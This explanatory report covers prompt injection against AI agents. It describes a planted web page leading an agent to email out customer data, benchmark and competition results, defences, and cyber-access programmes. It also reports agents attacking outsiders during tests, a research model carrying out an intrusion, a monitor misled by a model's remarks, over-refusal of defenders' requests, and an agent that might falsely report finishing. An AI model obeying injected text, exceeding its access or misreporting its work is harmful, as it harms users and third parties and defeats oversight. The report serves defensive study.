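Mythos 5's remarks about a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor, apparently by accident. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider deliberately misleads a model by placing instructions in a web page, email, document or other material that an agent will read. The outsider needs no password and no access to the agent. A read-only tool may therefore let an outsider influence how the agent uses all its other tools.

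### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness adds tool results to the conversation, so the model receives strangers' text in the same sequence as its instructions. Markers show which parts came from a tool, and developers train models to give those parts less authority, but nothing guarantees that a model will do so.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, because programs pasted strangers' text into database commands. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models "inherently confusable" and warns that no product can remove the risk completely. An NCSC expert quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explains that a model only predicts the next token, whether the text before it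 is data or an instruction.

Suppose the garden centre's agent can search the web, read the customer database and send email. The manager asks it to compare three suppliers' prices. One supplier's page includes a sentence written for AI readers that presents sending the customer list to the supplier as a step in the comparison. The harness adds the whole page to the conversation. If the model treats the sentence as part of its task, it requests the customer list and then requests an email sending the list to the supplier. The harness runs both requests because the agent has permission to use both tools. The manager receives an accurate price comparison and has no reason to suspect that the list was sent.

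The same model might ignore the sentence on another day, since its output varies from run to run. It might also act on the sentence much later. Anthropic warns that agents which save notes for future tasks can save an attacker's false information and rely on it long after the page has gone. Such material can also come from other agents. For example, one of AISI's agents left public notes that later agents used.

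### Dangerous combinations

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. This kind of theft fails if any one of them is missing. The table shows how adding a single tool can complete the combination at the garden centre. It assumes the search tool returns only text from a search engine and can't open addresses the agent makes up.

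| The agent already has | What is missing | The tool that completes the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and the customer database | A way to send information out | Email |
| Web search and email | Private data | The customer database |
| The customer database and email to approved suppliers | Untrusted content and a way to reach strangers | A browser |
| Email to anyone and the customer database, but no incoming mail | Untrusted content | Web search |

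In the last row, a tool that only reads completes the combination. A browser can supply two of the three ingredients. It reads pages that strangers wrote, and it can send information out, because a web address can contain information that reaches the site's owner when the agent opens it. An ordinary mailbox supplies all three, since strangers can write to it, it holds private messages, and it can send replies.

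Willison points out that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different developers. Each developer can secure their own tool, but only the person who connects the tools can see the whole combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to damage other than theft. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injected instructions, Meta advises that an unsupervised agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details would therefore ask before every booking. A research agent could use the open web freely if its browser wasn't logged in to any of the user's accounts.

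Such rules are attractive because they don't depend on recognising an attack. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, because attackers can keep trying until something gets through.

Willison welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but later objected that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. For example, the garden centre's agent could order 500 lemon trees because of an instruction on a web page. The rule's exception for supervised agents also depends on the quality of the supervision, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

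Meta's rule counts properties within a single session, so it also misses attacks that span sessions. An agent that saves notes can carry an attacker's text from a session with web access into one with private data. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms such as false answers, and that it suits background agents poorly because nobody is available to approve their actions. The rule also treats all private data alike, though leaking a staff rota matters less than leaking medical records. It works best as a quick way to find the agents that need closer attention.

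### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed attacks

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, has become a standard way to measure these attacks. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which the attacker can change only what the tools return, not the user's request, the developer's instructions or the tools' descriptions. The agent works on an ordinary task, and one of the tool results contains the attacker's instruction. Attack success is the percentage of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and usefulness is the percentage of users' tasks it completes. Researchers need both numbers because an agent that refused every request would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

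Early tests used attack texts that researchers had written in advance. These had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) likewise found no successful attacks in 24 browser runs each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, even though the model was told in some runs to follow any instructions it saw on a page. But zero successes in 24 runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 12%, and the attacker did not adapt after failed attempts.

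A real attacker can change the text and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted, according to Willison's summary. Most of the defences had originally been published with attack success rates close to zero. Adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, and human attackers in a prize competition beat all of them.

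### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan held another competition in late 2025 with AI developers and the British and American AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

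Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools such as email and shopping services (4.8%), followed by agents operating a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Results from coding agents may therefore understate the risk to other kinds of agent.

The success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%). Success rates were also lower because an attack had to stay hidden to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but in almost half of those cases its final reply revealed the attack or failed another test.

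Attackers in the competition could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound holds only for attackers of similar skill and persistence. Successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants hadn't run out of ideas when the competition ended.

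Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By the autumn, attacks from the competition worked less than 1% of the time when testers replayed them on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In the first competition's replays, attacks had worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The sets of attacks may differ, but such a large drop probably reflects real progress.

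Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger automated attacker and found that it could still reliably mislead models that did well on these tests. Every model they tested became easier to mislead as the attacker became more capable. The attacker tried to trigger a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as recording someone's health data during a task about booking a tutor. This tests whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, but a model that does so might still refuse a harmful instruction. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models, so the results don't show how often an attack would succeed against Google's finished products.

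### Browser agents

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published by Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, tests models against attacks taken from real websites. The researchers collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year and found more than 32,000 containing instructions meant to redirect an agent. They rebuilt the pages with fictional names and tested seven models on 1,024 tasks in a sandbox. If the original attack text failed, an automated attacker could revise it based on what the agent did, making up to 64 attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded for four of the models.

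| Model | Original text | After revision | Revised, to change the answer | Revised, to cause an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

Part of the increase may come from more attempts. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 0.49% chance of following the original text each time, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed on about 27% of tasks. The actual rate was 65%, so revising the text probably helped a great deal. An attacker who targets a public product can practise similarly on their own copy, though they may not see as much of the agent's work as the automated attacker did.

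Attacks meant only to change the agent's answer succeeded far more often against Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 than attacks meant to make it take an action. An agent with no action tools can therefore still repeat an attacker's false price or fake recommendation, and the harm depends on whether the user believes it.

Developers can also use a separate detector to check pages before the agent reads them. Of the general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall detection score, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Perplexity's own small detector wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 7.4%, depending on the page's format. The harmless pages were copies of the attacked ones with the attack removed, so false alarms may be more or less common in ordinary browsing.

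Models didn't always resist attacks that they could recognise. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injected instruction, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it separately. While working on another task, a model seems to miss attacks that it can detect when it only has to classify the page, which is a good reason to make detection a separate step.

### What a defence costs

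Another defence leaves the model unchanged and checks what it tries to do. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software that examines every tool call just before it runs. An authority check uses the user's own request to determine what the agent may do, and blocks calls that go further. Text from a web page can't widen this authority, because the check never treats it as part of the request. A data-path check blocks risky calls that private or untrusted information may have influenced. A third component repairs some calls and can restore a blocked call if the authority check approves it.

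The researchers switched these parts on and off in an ablation with one model, Qwen-3.8-27B. On the AgentDojo tasks, the results were as follows.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Users' tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 |
| Data-path check | 0 | 13.6 |
| Authority check | 0 | 64.6 |
| Repair and restoration | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| All three | 0 | 67.2 |

Three of these defences stopped every attack, but the data-path check also blocked most of the useful work. It blocks all influence from untrusted information, and nearly everything an agent does on the web depends on such information. The full system completed 9.6 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent, a loss of one in eight of the tasks that agent completed. The authority check alone did almost as well as the full system.

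The results were weaker in some other tests. On the complete AgentDojo benchmark, the same model lost only 2.9 points of usefulness. But with the other two models, the success rate of the most effective group of attacks fell from about 100% to 5% and 8%, rather than to zero. On AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks in the ablation, the full system reduced the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 33.3%.

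Li and colleagues also tested PACE against an automated attacker that could adapt to it, with up to 50 attempts at each of 30 AgentDojo cases. The attacker succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%. All 30 attacks aimed at actions outside the user's authority, which PACE is best placed to stop. If the garden centre's manager asks the agent to email customers tonight's forecast, the agent could still send a false forecast from a web page, because the manager has authorised the email.

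*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides separate evidence for putting checks outside the model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect its secrets eventually failed against an attacker who adapted over hundreds of rounds. A filter in ordinary software, which checked replies before they were sent, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result may not carry over to attacks through tools, because the attacks tested seem to have come through the conversation, and a secret is easier to define than an unwanted email.

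### Security agents and hostile targets

A security agent looks for hostile text, which most agents encounter only occasionally. A scanner returns whatever a server sends back, so the server's owner, or an intruder who controls the server, can write part of what the agent reads. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that these agents turn the model's output directly into commands. The agents often also hold passwords and maps of the customer's network. A penetration-testing agent therefore has all three properties in Meta's rule, and removing any of them would stop it from doing its job.

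*Cybersecurity AI* (August 2025) reported that all 14 kinds of attack tested allowed hostile servers to take control of a security agent. Developers have since trained models to resist such attacks, so this result is better evidence that the danger exists than of how often a current agent would fail. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes a similar danger to agents that examine suspicious programs, in which the attack comes from the file itself.

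Defenders' agents also read text written by attackers. A company's systems log attempted break-ins, including details the intruder chose, such as a false username. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, put instructions in such logs and asked GPT-4o-mini to classify the events, summarise them or recommend a response. On average, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without a defence and 11.8% with the strongest defence they tried.

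These averages understate the danger because they include kinds of attack that almost never worked, and an attacker would choose one that did. The most effective attack on summaries succeeded 38% of the time under the strongest defence and 96% of the time without one. In the undefended cases, the model rarely labelled the intrusion harmless. More often, it left the intrusion out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so a supervisor who only looked for a "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

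The test used one old model, artificial records and no tools, and the attackers couldn't learn from their failures. A newer model might resist attacks better, but a persistent attacker might do more damage, especially if the agent could close alerts or change security settings.

Defenders can turn the same weakness against criminals' agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, which sets up fake services containing instructions that distract or disrupt an attacking agent. Such decoys could also mislead an authorised tester's agent if nobody had warned the tester. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that they rely on prompt injection, which developers increasingly train models to resist. If that training succeeds, it will protect a company's agent from hostile web pages, but it will also protect a criminal's agent from decoys.

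## How developers and governments limit access

Developers also limit who can use their strongest models for security work, and with which tools, because training a model to resist hostile web pages doesn't help when the harmful request comes from the agent's own user. A company loses sales when it turns users away, so its access rules are fairly good evidence of which combinations of model and tool it considers risky, though government pressure and the wish to look responsible may also influence the rules.

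### User, model, tool and network

Suppose someone asks an agent to break into the garden centre's website to test its security. The developer can check who the user is and ask for evidence that the centre agreed to the test. It can also train the model to refuse such requests, or run a cyber classifier that blocks them. Whoever runs the harness can leave out the exploitation framework, or make a person approve each use of it. Network controls can limit the agent's traffic to the centre's website.

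All of these limits have gaps. A verified user may lie about their purpose, or a thief may be using the account. The model can't contact the target's owner to confirm that the user has permission. Removing a tool achieves little if the agent can find a substitute, and restricting the agent's network access to the target protects other systems but not the target itself.

Network limits also depend on software that may have flaws. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied their software packages, according to OpenAI (2026). Allowing only downloads is still safer than allowing an open connection.

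Limits on the user and the model work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, needs no account to use it and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

### One model, sold with and without a filter

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers block requests to do penetration testing or write exploits, and the older Opus 4.8 answers them instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic vets its direct users.

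When Anthropic tested its models on rediscovering 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and its restricted predecessor, Mythos 5.1, found 78.3%. Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. A public model can therefore be better at this work than a restricted one, and the classifier keeps the public from using that ability. Outside security and biology, the classifier may reduce performance only slightly. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards.

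The tool around a model also affects how freely Anthropic sells it. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Pogorelec reports that business customers can now use Mythos 5.2 there without joining the vetting programme. In Claude Security, the model looks for flaws in code, whereas a user with a command line could use the same model against somebody else's network.

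Anthropic makes a similar distinction for companies that want to build on its less restricted models. A security firm can apply to have its own staff use the models and give customers a finished report. A firm can also apply to sell a defensive product if customers can't direct the models or see their raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

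Anthropic limited early access to Claude in Chrome, which lets Claude operate a web browser, without checking users' purposes. According to its March submission to NIST, Anthropic first released the tool to about a thousand subscribers on an expensive plan. It used what it learned from them to build safeguards before opening the tool to all paying users. The main danger it had in mind came from web pages, so checking who the users were would have helped less than limiting their number.

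### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations received the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release.

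About a week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter. An Anthropic executive told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative, so the filter might also send some legitimate security work to a different model. Axios reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview.

In October, Anthropic merged its access schemes into one programme with three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2.

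| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected weaknesses | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house testing teams | Organisations authorised to test such systems |
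| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, physical damage and attacks that make a service unavailable. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose.

An in-house team that wants Red Team access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. All Red Team applicants must attest that they run background checks, use devices their organisation controls and limit outgoing network connections. Anthropic therefore relies on its customers for part of the network control and largely takes their word that it is in place.

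Good security doesn't guarantee an applicant access. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access. Anthropic reviews applicants for the Specialized tier together with the US government.

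The restriction has loosened quickly. In April, about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview. By December, an independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport could apply to use its much stronger successor for defensive work and expect an answer in two days. An attacker could also apply, but would have to give a false story or use somebody else's identity. With some exceptions, Anthropic requires approved applicants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

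### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its programme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) called the company's most capable model yet for security work. The programme now governs access to Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to organisations. OpenAI explained at the end of November that most differences between the tiers depend on the model.

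| Model | Ordinary users | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

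Anthropic gives every tier the same models but varies which tasks they will do. OpenAI varies both the tasks and the models, and the way it divides models between tiers matches their results on AISI's hardest cyber range. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Blue members can use with fewer refusals, failed every attempt. The two Astra models, which normally require Red access, broke in on every run they finished. OpenAI doesn't give these results as its reason, but both companies seem to worry most about a strong model that can attack freely.

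Approval has no effect until an administrator switches the access on, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also turn it on for the request. This is a useful precaution because an agent doing ordinary work keeps its normal safeguards even if its owner belongs to the programme. Members can't pass their access on to customers and may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

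OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the checks on identity and purpose "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside other safeguards.

### Refusals on legitimate work

Defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers. For example, someone who finds malware on a company computer and someone who wants to write malware both need to know how it stays hidden.

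In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse requests from cyber defenders. They collected 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware, 22.7% for assessing weaknesses and 18.9% for responding to an incident. No model refused to analyse a log. These figures count vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the share of outright refusals was lower.

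Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models refuse.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, so the words themselves may not be the cause. A classifier trained to predict refusals from only such words and claims of permission did little better than chance, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request did well.

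The models refused students more often when they said they had permission, 21.8% of the time against 11.6%. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. When the researchers removed the claim from the refused requests and tried again, the overall refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, since a model may answer on a second try even if the wording stays the same. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, but this is its weakest figure because the other published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

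A person can rephrase a refused question or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about a defensive agent that is refused partway through an incident, leaves the system exposed and reports that it has finished. Its instructions would probably include a statement that it has permission, and that statement might make a refusal more likely.

The access programmes partly solve this problem because the developer checks permission before the conversation starts, so the model no longer has to judge a claim that anyone could type. Both companies warn that members will still have some requests blocked.

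Filters on public models have also begun to block fewer requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer security requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, or about 55% fewer overall. If all the blocked requests were in those two subjects, roughly three quarters of those blocked by Fable 5.1 were about security. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the drop came from fewer false alarms rather than more missed attacks. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still describes its public models' safeguards as blocking "most cyber work", though they allow people to review code and look for weaknesses in their own software.

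Access limits do the most harm to defenders who haven't applied for access in advance. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardest cyber range, so a company that applied for Anthropic's Defense tier after discovering such an attack might not get an answer until a day after the attack had succeeded. Hugging Face's staff investigated the July intrusion with their own open-source models, and OpenAI added the company to its trusted access programme afterwards.

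### How much a delay is worth

The developers expect restrictions to work only for a while. Anthropic wrote in April that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread to other developers, perhaps including some with no commitment to safety. OpenAI, in its cybersecurity action plan, considers it unlikely that such abilities will remain limited to a few companies.

Supporters of restriction argue that the delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far received a high or critical rating. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only some partners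 answered its survey. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws have been repaired, or how many the partners would have found without Mythos.

Restricting access also seems to have kept some attackers from using the strongest models. Anthropic's investigators found no cyber attacks carried out with Fable or Mythos, though they could have missed some.

Opponents of restriction argue that attackers have good alternatives. Scanners, password crackers and complete attack toolkits are free, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. No one controls who uses capable open-weight models. The hacker who breached about 100 companies in the autumn used DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. Most intruders still get in through stolen passwords and old flaws, which don't require the best model. Restrictions could help attackers if they mainly slow down security staff who follow the rules.

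Both arguments can be right about different attacks. Suppose restriction keeps a model that is good at finding unknown flaws away from criminals for six months. A software company that uses the model to find and fix its flaws in that time benefits greatly, as do customers who install the updates. A small shop with a reused password gains almost nothing, because an attacker with an open-weight model can already get in. Restriction therefore makes most sense for the few models that can do something open-weight models can't, and only while that remains true. It also makes more sense if small organisations can get access quickly, since they have the fewest other defences.

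### Evaluators' new rules

After its agents attacked outsiders in July, AISI began requiring staff to justify internet access for a test. Such access had previously been the default on its cyber ranges. AISI is building detailed network controls into those ranges and adding monitoring that can block actions outside the test's scope as they happen. It also now checks that the permitted route to a solution works, and it is searching past tests for similar behaviour.

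These changes may make the tests less realistic, because a real attacker can download anything. A model that fails in a closed range might succeed with one more tool. AISI could measure how much the restriction matters, without giving the agent full internet access, by running the same task with a list of approved downloads and then with none.

OpenAI put stricter controls on its infrastructure, accepting that they would slow its research. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model that had carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and promised stronger containment and monitoring during both training and testing.

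Monitoring a model's tool calls could catch problems that its written output does not show, as Anthropic found when it removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the records its monitor read. A harness that checks each call can also block it, whereas a filter on the final answer may act too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

Stein's proposal to track public MCP tools would extend monitoring beyond a single company. But a tool can change after someone has counted or approved it. Anthropic points out in its submission to NIST that the operator of a remote tool can change how it works at any time, while a user can inspect a locally installed version and keep it fixed. Whoever approves a remote tool would therefore need to keep checking it.

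### Government orders

The US government has already cut off access to a public model. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

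The government let a small group of American security firms use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for its models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can bring the controls back. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", which is a fair description for a European hospital that relies on such a model for its defence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

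Other US limits at the time were voluntary. An executive order invited developers to offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't quite the process the company thought best.

### Who answers for an agent's intrusion

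The main laws against hacking are older than AI agents and depend on what a person intended or knew. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the person must also know that the access is unauthorised. A criminal who sends an agent to break into a company meets these conditions, even if the agent chooses every step. These laws fit the intrusions during testing less well, because the testers didn't intend their agents to enter anyone else's systems. A victim might still sue for compensation, since civil courts can hold people responsible for carelessness.

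An agent can also do harm while using only access that its owner gave it. US federal law defines a security incident partly as something that happens "without lawful authority". Anthropic told NIST in a submission that an agent acting against its owner's wishes arguably still has that authority. For example, if the garden centre gives its agent the customer database, the agent can use it in a way the manager never imagined without breaking in. Anthropic asked NIST to develop terms for such failures, but the request doesn't change anyone's legal duties. The argument doesn't apply to the companies whose systems agents entered in 2026, because those companies had given the agents no access.

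Existing laws also cover tools, mostly without banning them. In the UK, it is an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for computer crime. A developer can still publish a scanner for honest testers, which helps explain why attack toolkits circulate openly as penetration-testing software. The EU's AI Act lists the tools a model can access among the criteria for deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act has no list of security tools that an agent may or may not use. EU financial regulators have urged firms to improve how they prevent and detect cyber risks from advanced AI, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

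Contracts fill some of the gaps. OpenAI makes members of its programme responsible for staying within their approved scope, and its rules forbid going beyond the permission a system's owner has given. A penetration-testing firm whose agent enters a third party's network without permission would therefore have trouble blaming the model. But the contract can't settle what the firm or OpenAI owes the third party, who never signed it.
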